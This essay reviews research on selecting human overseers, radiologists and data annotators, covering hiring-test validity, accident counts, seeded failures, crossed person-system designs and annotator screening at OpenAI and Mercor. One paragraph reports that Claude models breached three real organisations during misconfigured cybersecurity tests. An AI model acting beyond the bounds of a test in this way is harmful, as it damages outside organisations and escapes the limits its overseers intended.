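Validity varies widely around these averages from one setting to another. For structured interviews it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66, and a cautious employer may reasonably prefer a method with a slightly lower average but a better worst case. Combining methods also offsets much of the drop in estimated validity from the re-analysis. Across combinations of up to five common methods, the average validity was 0.51 with the old estimates and 0.47 with the new ones.

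### The dispute over cognitive tests

The sharpest replies concern cognitive ability tests, which lost their place at the top of the list. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged the decision not to correct studies of current employees for range restriction, and described conditions under which the restriction can be large. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can be large, but only if the test correlates above 0.70 with the original hiring method and the company hired one applicant in ten or fewer. They think it implausible that most of the studies met both conditions. In their formal reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they add that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists.

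Two other critics, Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, defend the older estimate, which came from studies of a US government aptitude test. That estimate assumed that applicants' scores varied 50% more than employees' scores. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues applied a similar method to newer studies of the same test, covering about 38,000 people, and found a difference of only 6%. A recalculation of the older data gives about 16%. The correction formula would raise the new estimate of 0.31 to 0.44 using the 50% figure, 0.33 using 6% and 0.35 using 16%. The newer data favour Sackett and colleagues, though their estimate is probably a little too low because they make no such correction.

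A meta-analysis of 113 more recent studies, all from this century, which Sackett co-wrote, found an even lower average validity of 0.23 for cognitive tests. Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that it over-represents studies designed to promote rival tests. Sackett and his co-authors did not find that bias in preliminary checks. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, calls the revision premature, and he and several of the other critics renewed their case in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

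For high-stakes work, the most important objection may be that these studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings. A supervisor may rate an overseer highly for being punctual and helpful without knowing how many failures the overseer missed. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to supervisors' ratings of overall performance. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes review evidence on other measures and point out that cognitive ability predicts handgun marksmanship better than it predicts supervisors' ratings.

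How well a test predicts performance also depends on whether the performance measure captures someone's best work or their usual work. Sackett and colleagues describe a US Army project in which observers watched soldiers do set tasks, such as repairing a broken radio, and ticked off each correct step. Most people make an effort for a short time while someone is watching. Performance over months depends on effort as well as skill, so Sackett and colleagues expect cognitive ability to predict it less well than performance on short, observed tasks. A company that hires overseers for long, quiet shifts needs to predict their usual work.

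### When the outcome is a rare accident

Instead of using supervisors' ratings, researchers can check whether people with better scores have fewer accidents. This hardly works for rare accidents, because who has one depends mostly on chance.

Suppose 1,000 operators all have the same risk, an average of 0.1 incidents a year. The number of incidents per operator then follows the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. In one year, about 905 operators will have no incident, about 90 will have one, and about 5 will have two or more. Those five will have the same risk next year as everyone else, even though they may look more dangerous, so replacing them with new operators of the same kind would not reduce the expected number of incidents.

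Such records barely show real differences in risk. If half the operators have a risk of 0.05 a year and the other half 0.15, about 88 operators will have one incident and about 6 will have two or more. Nobody could reliably distinguish these counts from the 90 and 5 expected by chance if all operators had the same risk.

The same problem makes selection tests hard to validate. Even a perfect test, one that revealed each operator's true risk, would correlate only 0.16 with the number of incidents in that year. A test that correlated 0.4 with true risk, which would be very good, would correlate about 0.06 with incidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need a year of records from about 2,000 operators. Waymo, with about 70 agents on duty at a time, has far fewer. With ten years of records, the perfect test's correlation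 would rise to 0.45, but the operators, the software and the job all change over that time.

### The idea of accident proneness

In 1919 Major Greenwood and Hilda Woods published accident counts for women in British munitions factories and compared them with three explanations: pure chance, a change in a worker's risk after a first accident, and unequal risks from the start. Unequal risks generally fitted the counts best. In 1926 the psychologists Eric Farmer and E. G. Chambers used the term "accident proneness" for a personal tendency to have accidents and looked for tests that could identify it.

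The idea appealed to employers because it suggested that removing a few people would prevent most accidents. Supporters often noted that a small share of workers had most of the accidents, but chance alone can produce this pattern. In the example above, all operators have the same risk, yet fewer than 10% of them have all of the incidents in a year. Alexander Mintz and Milton Blum argued in 1949 that the observed distribution of accidents should therefore be compared with the one that chance would produce.

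Even when more people have repeated accidents than chance predicts, the cause may not lie in the person. A. G. Arbous and J. E. Kerrich argued in 1951 that the pattern Greenwood had found could arise in more than one way. For example, a worker at a dangerous machine will have more accidents than a colleague at a safe one, and the records will look the same as if the first worker were careless. A 2007 meta-analysis by Ellen Visser and colleagues found more people with repeated accidents than chance predicts, so some people probably are at higher risk. But an employer can't use that finding to identify them at a job interview, or to tell how much of their extra risk would remain in another job.

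### Measuring catches with seeded failures

An employer who can't wait for accidents can place known errors, called seeded failures, in the normal flow of work to measure whether a person catches them. Each one gives a clear result, catch or miss, and the employer decides how many to use.

A test needs many seeded failures to tell two good overseers apart. Suppose one overseer catches 95% of failures and another catches 99%. The second misses a fifth as many, which is a large difference in safety. But if each is tested on 20 seeded failures, the first has a 36% chance of catching them all, and the second has an 18% chance of missing at least one. The table shows how often each would pass tests of different lengths, assuming that all the failures are equally hard to catch and that catches are independent.

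| Seeded failures | Misses allowed | 95% catcher passes | 99% catcher passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 36% | 82% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 5% | 96% |

With 59 seeded failures and no misses allowed, the test screens out most of the weaker overseers but also rejects nearly half of the better ones. An employer therefore needs about 120 to 180 seeded failures per person. If one item in 100 is seeded and each item takes a minute, a test with 124 seeded failures has 12,400 items and takes more than 200 hours. Seeding failures more often would shorten the test, but frequent failures may make overseers more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

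Checking whether a selection test works is easier than judging an individual, because errors in measuring each person partly average out over a large group. Suppose half of the overseers catch 95% of failures and half catch 99%, and each faces 20 seeded failures. A perfect selection test would correlate about 0.47 with their results, compared with 0.16 for a year of incidents in the earlier example. If a test correlated 0.4 with true ability, detecting that would take about 225 overseers instead of 2,000 operators. The seeded failures have to resemble real ones, because an overseer who catches every obvious error may still miss silent ones.

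## Separating the effect of people from the effect of system design

Even a good selection test measures only how people differ on the system they were tested on. An employer can't tell from the results how much of a site's safety record comes from the staff, because sites with different records usually differ in both staff and system.

### One table of miss rates

A simple model treats a crew's miss rate on a system as a sum:

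miss rate = average + person term + system term + interaction + chance

The person term is how far a crew's misses, taken across all systems, are above or below average. The system term is the same measure for a system across all crews. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular crew does on a particular system than those two terms predict. Chance is the random variation in any finite set of records.

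Suppose that crew A at one hospital misses 4% of its software's failures, while crew B at another hospital, with other software, misses 10%. Suppose also that somebody has tried each crew on the other hospital's system. (These figures are invented.)

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 4% | 9% |
| Crew B | 7% | 10% |

The share of the 6-point gap between the hospitals that is attributed to people depends on whether the crew or the system is swapped first. If hospital A takes on the other hospital's crew first, misses rise from 4% to 7%, and taking on its system then raises them to 10%, so people account for 3 of the 6 points, or half. If hospital A swaps the system first, misses rise from 4% to 9% and the crew adds only 1 point, so people account for one sixth.

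Both orders are valid, but they give different answers because crew A's advantage is 3 points on system A and only 1 point on system B. System B may hide information that a skilled crew would have used. In the model, the average is 7.5%, the crews fall 1 point above and below it, the systems fall 2 points above and below it, and the interaction shifts every cell by half a point. Averaging the two orders attributes 2 of the 6 points, or a third, to people. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't describe any change a hospital could make.

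A manager can choose between changes without knowing what share of the difference between the hospitals is due to people. The effect of each change is the difference between the hospital's current cell in the table and a neighbouring one. If hospital B can make only one change, a new crew would lower its miss rate by 1 point and a new system would lower it by 3. If hospital A replaces its crew with one like crew B, it should expect 3 more misses per 100 failures.

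Real records usually contain only crew A's 4% miss rate on system A and crew B's 10% miss rate on system B. The whole gap is due to people if each crew would have had the same miss rate on the other system, and due to the systems if either crew would have missed 4% on system A and 10% on system B. The records would be identical in both cases. More years of data would reduce the role of chance but would not show which explanation is right. Neither would data from more hospitals, if those that buy better software also hire better staff. Comparisons of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have the same problem, because different crews operated them.

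### The same people on several systems

The direct remedy is to have each crew work on both systems, which fills in the missing crew-system combinations. Half the crews should start on system A and half on system B, since otherwise practice and fatigue would affect one system more than the other. Both systems also need the same underlying cases. If system A settles the easy cases itself and passes on only the hard ones, its crews will look worse than they are.

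This takes many cases, especially to measure the interaction. With 200 seeded failures in each cell of the table, the 2-point difference between crew A's two advantages would have a standard error of 3.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, researchers would need about 5,400 failures per cell. They would need about 1,350 to detect the average difference of 2 points between the crews. Regression to the mean is also a risk if researchers use the same readings to identify weak readers and to measure how much a new system helps them, as could happen in work like *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*.

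Crossing also helps with annotators, with items in place of systems. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into item difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. It also allows for annotators who interpret the same item differently. The parts add up on the log-odds scale, so a given tendency multiplies an annotator's odds of error by the same factor on easy and hard items.

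In one study, four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

How much annotators' error rates varied depended heavily on what counted as an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, the standard deviation was 0.74 for items and 0.30 for annotators. When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, the standard deviation was 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. Under the first definition, an annotator one standard deviation worse than average errs on about 23% of typical items, compared with 18% for an average annotator. Under the second, the rates are about 21% and 7%.

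Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement in this task reflects stable differences between people. But four annotators are very few for measuring how much annotators vary. Even if each person's tendency were known exactly, a standard deviation of 1.19 among four people would be compatible with a population value anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.4, assuming a bell curve. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their components are hard to separate when few annotators label the same items. All four annotators worked on one task under one procedure, so the study can't show how much would have changed with a different form or set of instructions.

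### Chest X-rays assigned almost at random

Researchers can rarely move doctors between systems. But if a hospital gives each case to whichever doctor is available, every doctor gets a similar mix of patients on the same system, so lasting differences in their results must come from the doctors. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because it works much like random assignment, although nobody deliberately randomizes the cases.

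Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used it to study how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Their data came from emergency departments at 104 stations of the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers, between 1999 and 2015. After exclusions, the data included 4,663,840 chest X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. They counted a case as missed if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within ten days.

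The radiologists differed widely in their diagnosis rates and miss rates. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If those radiologists were just as skilled as the others but more cautious, they should have missed fewer. Suppose that two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 90 patients, with 45 correct diagnoses and 45 false alarms, and misses 5 cases. The second diagnoses it in 120 patients, with 35 correct diagnoses and 85 false alarms, and misses 15 cases. The second radiologist has both more false alarms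 and more missed cases, so caution can't explain the difference.

The comparison works even if nobody knows how many patients had pneumonia, as long as the number is the same for both radiologists. Each extra diagnosis can prevent at most one miss, so if one of two equally skilled radiologists diagnoses 10 more patients, that radiologist should have between 0 and 10 fewer misses. Any result outside this range shows a difference in skill.

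Comparing radiologists' skill depends on how patients are assigned to them. *The role of diagnostic skill*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study by Chan and colleagues, points out that a radiologist who regularly got sicker patients would diagnose more cases and miss more without being any less skilled. Chan and colleagues therefore compared radiologists working at the same station and adjusted for the hour, the day of the week and the month. They also checked whether 77 characteristics of the patients and the X-ray orders could predict which kind of radiologist a patient got. These characteristics strongly predicted whether the patient had a diagnosis of pneumonia, but they hardly predicted the kind of radiologist.

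Patient characteristics weren't perfectly balanced across radiologists in the full sample. The balance was much better at 44 stations that the researchers chose because patients' ages didn't differ between radiologists, and the link between diagnosing more and missing more was even stronger there. They also tried 1,024 combinations of adjustments for patient characteristics, and none brought the link close to zero. Patients may still have been sorted in ways the researchers didn't measure, but that sorting would have to follow a pattern that 77 variables barely pick up.

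### Skill, preference and the 78%

Chan and colleagues needed a model to measure skill separately from caution. In the model, every patient has a true state, and the radiologist sees a blurred version of it. Skill is the correlation between the true state and what the radiologist sees. It averages 0.85, and is 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists and 0.93 at the 90th. Caution is captured by preference, which is how bad the radiologist considers a miss compared with a false alarm. The average radiologist acts as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad, and should therefore diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + 6.71), or 13%.

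This also explains why weaker radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often. They can confidently rule it out in fewer patients, so more patients stay above the 13% threshold. Diagnosing those patients is sensible given what the radiologist can see. Weaker radiologists still miss more cases because some patients with pneumonia look healthy to them.

The researchers then used the model to estimate what would happen if all radiologists had average skill but kept their own preferences. Variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39%, and variation in miss rates by 78%. If they all had average preferences but kept their own skill, variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 29%, and variation in miss rates wouldn't change significantly. The 39% and 29% don't have to add up to 100%, because skill and preference interact, much as crews and systems do in the table of miss rates.

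The 78% is the share of the differences between radiologists in missed pneumonia cases that disappears when skill is equal. It is not the share of all missed pneumonia that is due to people rather than to the system. The study compares colleagues within a station, who all work under the same system, so it does not measure how many misses a better system would prevent at every station.

Besides talent, "skill" here also includes effort, help from junior doctors, and how clearly the radiologist reports the finding to the treating physician. More skilled radiologists were older, read more chest X-rays, spent longer on their reports and wrote shorter ones. Skill had little relation to medical school rank. A hospital that wants fewer misses can't tell from these figures whether to hire differently, train more or allow more time per report.

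Making all radiologists apply the same diagnostic threshold is a popular design change, but in the model it would do more harm than good, because weaker radiologists would lose the extra caution that partly compensates for their poor readings. Pairing radiologists at random and combining what they see would close 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis. Chan and colleagues call this an upper bound because it assumes that the paired radiologists' errors are independent. Even so, pairing might achieve much of what better selection could.

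### Windscreen fitters on a new contract

Pay changes who works at a company as well as how hard they work, so a rise in output after a pay reform could come from either. Separating the two requires data on individual workers before and after the change.

*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) used data from Safelite, the largest US installer of car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 the company moved its fitters from hourly wages to piece rates, at about $20 per windscreen with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. The records covered 3,707 fitters over 19 months. Because the company switched in stages, most fitters worked under both systems.

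With adjustments for month and year, the switch to piece rates raised the logarithm of daily output by 0.36, a gain of 43%. When Lazear compared each fitter only with himself, the rise was 0.20, or 22%. The same people were therefore producing more, and this incentive effect accounted for about five ninths of the total rise in the logarithm. The working paper gives the gains as 36% and 20% because it reads the changes in the logarithm as percentages. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), the published version, gives the total gain as 44%.

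Some of the other four ninths was surely due to selection, but possibly not all of it. Turnover rose by about a fifth after the switch, mainly because slower fitters became more likely to leave than faster ones. But Lazear notes that the company may also have switched its best workers first. Safelite didn't randomize the order, and it started in areas with lower wages. Comparing each fitter's output before and after the switch removes that problem from the 0.20, but not from the remainder.

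Paid sick hours fell by almost 60%, but they hardly changed for individual fitters, because the people who took the most sick leave left and the company hired others who took less. The reform raised output mostly through incentives but cut sick leave almost entirely through selection, so an employer can't assume that the split between the two is the same for every outcome.

Comparing the same people under two pay systems doesn't isolate the effect of pay if the employer chooses the system according to working conditions. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects*, a study of tree planters' payroll records, also observed workers under both kinds of pay. But the firm chose the pay system after looking at the planting conditions, which affect how many trees anyone can plant. The study could therefore only place the effect of incentives between 5% and 32% of output. Assigning the pay system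 at random would have removed this uncertainty.

### Advertising one contract and paying another

Randomising once doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of incentives. If a company advertises a bonus in randomly chosen towns and then pays it there, those towns will differ from the others both in who applies and in how much workers earn for working harder. The company can separate the two effects by randomising the advertised contract and then, independently, the contract people actually work under.

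In *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, Leaver, Ozier, Serneels and Zeitlin (2021) separated the effect of who is hired from the effect of the contract they work under, using primary-school teachers in Rwanda. They divided the hiring of new teachers into 18 local labour markets, by district and subject, and drew lots to decide which of two contracts would be advertised in each. One promised 100,000 Rwandan francs to each teacher in the best-performing fifth, and the other promised 20,000 francs to every teacher, which costs the same on average. Once the teachers had taken up their posts, the researchers drew lots again between schools to decide which contract each teacher would receive.

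This created four groups. Teachers who had answered the same advertisement but worked under different contracts differed only in their incentives, while those who had answered different advertisements but worked under the same contract differed only in selection. Resignations over the surprise would have reintroduced selection, so the researchers gave everyone another 80,000 francs for staying until the end of the year. A teacher who had hoped for the 100,000-franc bonus and got the fixed contract could still earn 100,000.

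By the second year, the performance contract had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through teachers' effort alone, and by 0.20 when selection was included. The difference of about 0.04 is the estimated effect of selection, which is very uncertain because it is so small and the study covered only 18 labour markets. The bonus did attract somewhat different people. In an experimental game, those who had applied for it gave less money to pupils, which the researchers took as a sign of weaker intrinsic motivation, but they taught at least as effectively as the others.

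Selection thus contributed at most four ninths of the gain at Safelite and about a fifth in Rwanda. Two workplaces are too few to establish a general rule, and both figures cover only selection through a pay scheme, which affects who joins and who stays. An employer who tests applicants might gain either more or less from selection.

### Training, teams and selection in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project compared more of an employer's options at once. This research team recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. It measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't).

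The project randomly gave some volunteers training in probability and had some work in teams while others worked alone. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training, which took no more than about an hour, improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

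The project then selected the best 2% or so of its forecasters, named them superforecasters, and put them in elite teams for the following year. They beat everyone else by a wide margin, which is often cited as proof that picking the right people matters most.

The project didn't randomise which of its best forecasters joined elite teams. Superforecasters differed from other volunteers in ability, but they also had excellent teammates and a title to live up to. Tetlock and Gardner write that forecasters became about 50% more accurate when they joined an elite team. Selection can't explain that change, because the people were the same before and after. It could come from the teams, the title or more practice. To measure the effect of selection alone, the project would have had to pick some of its best forecasters at random and leave them working as before.

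The tournament does show that selecting people on their actual results can work. Most superforecasters stayed near the top in later years, whereas people who had only been lucky would have fallen back. But finding them took a year of scored forecasts, and few employers can test applicants for that long.

### Running these designs on an AI system

Some of these methods are easier to use with AI systems than in a hospital. If Waymo's software chose at random among the agents certified for a request, researchers would not need 77 variables to check that the assignment was random. The software could also randomly vary what the agent sees, which would fill in both rows and columns of the table of miss rates during ordinary work. In dangerous situations, a company would have to do this in simulation.

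Annotation firms could copy the Rwandan design. A firm could advertise payment per label in some places and payment per correct label in others, then assign the actual terms at random and compensate workers for any loss. This would show whether offering payment per correct label attracts more careful people or just makes people more careful.

Misses are harder to discover in harm labelling than in pneumonia diagnosis, where an untreated patient usually returns within days. A wrong harm label may never be discovered, so developers would have to rely on seeded failures or a second, trusted label. Systems also change during a study. If a developer updates the software halfway through, the table needs another column for the new version, because averaging over the update mixes the two versions. With annotators, filling a cell can mean training a whole model on one group's labels, because the outcome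 that matters is the model's behaviour.

The sizes of these effects don't transfer to AI systems. The 78% comes from doctors reading X-rays between 1999 and 2015. AI assistance could shrink the differences between doctors by helping the weakest most, or widen them if only the best notice its mistakes. Lazear's result is about speed, and Safelite's fitters had a reason not to rush, because they had to redo faulty work unpaid and pay for the glass. Annotators don't have that reason if nobody finds their errors.

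*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared groups of radiologists who received different forms of explanation from a language model. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning tended to do better than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, and better than the control group. The pattern was similar for radiologists with basic and advanced computer skills, and for those with more and less than 12 years of experience. This is consistent with a design effect that depends little on the user's computer skills or experience, but each subgroup had fewer than 60 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference between them.

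*Do as AI say* seems to show the opposite, a strong interaction between the doctor and the quality of the advice. Some 28% of radiologists rejected all the wrong advice they received, while another 28% got the diagnosis wrong every time the advice was wrong. An employer could use this result to justify hiring the first kind of radiologist only if each doctor saw enough wrong advice to rule out chance. If each saw only two pieces and had an even chance of rejecting each, 25% would reject both and 25% would follow both by chance alone. If each saw twenty, almost no one would reject all of it or follow all of it by chance, so the same result would show a lasting difference between radiologists.

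### Blaming the person or the system

After an accident, investigators have to name a cause without any of these designs. In "Human error: models and management" (*British Medical Journal*, 2000), the psychologist James Reason contrasted two ways of doing this. The person approach attributes an error to the individual's forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and the response is discipline, retraining or new rules. Investigators who take the system approach assume that people will make mistakes wherever they work, and try to find out why the defences failed to stop this one.

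Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from what people do at the time, such as a doctor's slip. Others have been there for years, such as an alarm that goes off so often that staff ignore it. Reason argued for the system approach because the best people sometimes make the worst mistakes, and because similar accidents recur with different people in the same job. Dismissing the person who made an error may therefore not prevent the next person from repeating it.

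That is a good argument that the effect of system design is often large, but it doesn't show that the effect of people is small. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists at the same stations, with similar patients, had miss rates from 0.2% to 1.8%, which is hard to explain if the effect of people is small. Reason's best-known point is that employers can change working conditions but not human nature. Selection doesn't require changing human nature, though, because it changes who does the work.

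Others object that the system approach can excuse too much. In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety*, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost (2009), two leaders of the patient-safety movement, argue that once a hospital has made hand-washing easy and explained the rule, doctors who keep ignoring it should face penalties. *Identification of Doctors at Risk of Recurrent Complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) found that 3% of Australian doctors accounted for 49% of formal complaints. As with accidents, chance and the type of work explain some of that concentration, but past complaints also strongly predicted further ones.

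The system approach can also become impossible to refute. Hiring is a procedure, so defenders of the approach can always describe an incompetent employee as a failure of the hiring system, which makes every accident a system failure by definition. Studies can avoid this problem by changing the system while keeping the same people, and by changing the people while keeping the same system, because each comparison could show an effect or no effect.

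In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Calling the tests misconfigured places the cause in the set-up, but somebody presumably chose the settings. A follower of the person approach could therefore describe the same event as an engineer's mistake and prescribe training, while a follower of the system approach would ask why a wrong setting could let a test reach real organisations. The incident alone can't show whether training or better system design would prevent more breaches. To find out, Anthropic would need to know how often other engineers make the same mistake with the same tools, and how often the same engineers make it with better tools.

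## How annotators are screened, and what expertise adds

Companies that hire annotators rarely run experiments to check whether their hiring works. They often need hundreds of people within days, so they rely on quick screens. Each screen measures something slightly different from accurate labelling, and people can pass most of them without being good at the work.

### From approval ratings to hidden checks

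The cheapest way to screen annotators is by a platform's approval rating. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, this is the share of a worker's past submissions that customers accepted, and customers often require at least 95%. Suppose a worker does 30% of tasks badly, but customers inspect only one submission in ten and accept the rest unseen. They will reject 3% of the work, leaving the worker with a rating of 97%, which is above the cutoff. Ratings still carry some information. Eyal Peer, Joachim Vosgerau and Alessandro Acquisti found in 2014 that workers with high ratings passed attention checks far more often than workers with low ones. But attention checks don't test whether a worker can recognise a faint bleed.

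A degree or job title shows that someone once met a standard in a field, but annotators also have to apply another person's definitions hundreds of times, in cases where their own habits differ. A credential also can't show who does the labelling, so a developer who pays for a lawyer's judgement may get a chatbot's instead. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed were struggling to stop crowdworkers from using language models. Professionals use them too. A spokeswoman for Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI developers, said some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Mint carried in January 2026.

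A qualification test is a small work sample, so it resembles the job more closely. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of harmful behaviour in the written reasoning of AI models, candidates labelled isolated sentences in a test that focused on easily confused labels. The researchers kept the 8 of 12 candidates who scored above 60%. By the formula for the gain from selection, hiring the top two thirds using a work-sample test of average validity (0.33) raises performance by only about 0.18 standard deviations. The test may still have been worth giving, because it can catch people who have completely misunderstood the task.

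Luck also affects who passes a short test. If the test has 20 items and the pass mark is 75%, an applicant who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of passing, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 20% chance of failing. Applicants who take the test at home can also look up the answers online or ask a chatbot.

Screening continues after hiring through hidden check questions with known answers, which work only if a careless annotator would get them wrong. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some annotators saw tags suggested by a language model. Each annotator labelled about 20 excerpts, with two check questions mixed in.

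The annotators who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. The check questions did not pick this up. Annotators failed them 11.6% of the time, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. In the main dataset, the checks were questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed, so ordinary annotators would fail each one about 7% to 13% of the time. The model probably also gets such easy questions right, and if so, a person who copies its answer passes.

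Timing would not have exposed the copying either. Annotators who saw suggestions took longer per excerpt, perhaps because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident. Language models scored significantly higher when Schroeder and colleagues graded them against the resulting labels. To catch such copying, a developer would have to include check questions that the common models get wrong.

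### How OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them by four criteria.

Candidates first marked which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political, and OpenAI's researchers compared the marks with their own. Candidates then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own too. Next, candidates wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. The cutoffs were 75% agreement on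 the first two tasks and a score of 6 on the third, but OpenAI applied them loosely and made the final choice subjectively.

A weak candidate could have passed parts of this screening. If a quarter of the test texts were sensitive (OpenAI gives no figure), someone who marked nothing as sensitive would agree with the researchers 75% of the time. Agreement on rankings shows that a candidate shares the researchers' judgement, including any mistakes in it. The last question favours confident candidates. OpenAI asked it because it wanted a team that could recognise offence to many different groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria. The writing task was probably the hardest to pass without ability, at least before chatbots could do it.

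OpenAI also hired a second group of annotators from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. It wanted to know whether people who had produced none of the training data would share the preferences of those who had. The two groups' preferences largely matched, and both clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from.

The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (± 1.3), and the screened ones 72.6% (± 1.5). If those margins are standard errors, the 4.7-point gap is about 2.4 times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If agreement were a measure of quality, this result would mean that OpenAI's screening selected worse annotators.

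But agreement measures consistency, not how well annotators judge. Annotators who read closely may agree less than those who always pick the longer answer, because one notices a false claim and another notices an insulting phrase. OpenAI had also looked for people sensitive to the preferences of different groups, which could itself lower agreement. In an earlier project on text summaries, OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time (± 4). The InstructGPT comparisons had no answer key, so the agreement figures can't show which group judged better.

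OpenAI measured how much the choice among screened annotators mattered. It split them into five groups and trained reward models, each on four of the groups. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Swapping some screened annotators for others would therefore have changed little. The instructions probably mattered more. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. A conscientious annotator could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders under the two sets.

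*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, found no further information about annotator selection for GPT-4 or later work. Only 19 of InstructGPT's annotators answered OpenAI's questionnaire, and OpenAI's table shows that 53% of them gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The survey instead describes 53% of InstructGPT's annotators as based in Southeast Asia.

### The market for paid professionals

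Since then, developers have moved from general crowdworkers towards people with professional experience. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains why. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever without being dependable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

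Mercor is one of the largest suppliers. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology companies, and it switched to supplying experts when AI developers kept asking for them. It hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. bianet, a Turkish news site, puts Mercor's annualised gross revenue at about $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. In November 2026 its chief executive announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). He wants the same network of experts to test AI agents for ordinary businesses, so Mercor's hiring methods could soon affect many systems beyond those built by the large laboratories.

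Applicants to Mercor start with a video interview conducted by an AI system. One applicant told 凤凰网 that the interviewer seemed to have read her CV and asked specific questions about it. A small percentage of applicants must also share their screens to show their work. According to bianet, AI interviewers on platforms of this kind assess the technical depth of answers, but also count filler words, measure speaking speed and use pacing and enunciation to judge how logically applicants think. This favours fluent speakers, although much of the work is reading and writing. Applicants can also rehearse, and they ask one another on Reddit how to pass. Some of those who reply have doctorates and say they have never got a contract.

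Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of its global talent pool. If that rate applied to the people it hired in 2025, between 1.5 and 3 million people would have had to apply. The company may be counting everyone who has ever created a profile, which would make the interview look more selective than it is.

Even if Mercor really accepts only 1% of applicants, the effect on quality depends on how well its AI interview predicts performance (its validity). The top 1% of scorers average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the AI interview were as valid as an average structured interview (0.42), hiring them would raise performance by about 1.1 standard deviations, which is a very large gain. With a validity of 0.1, the gain would be 0.27, and with a validity of zero, rejecting 99% of applicants would be no better than choosing at random.

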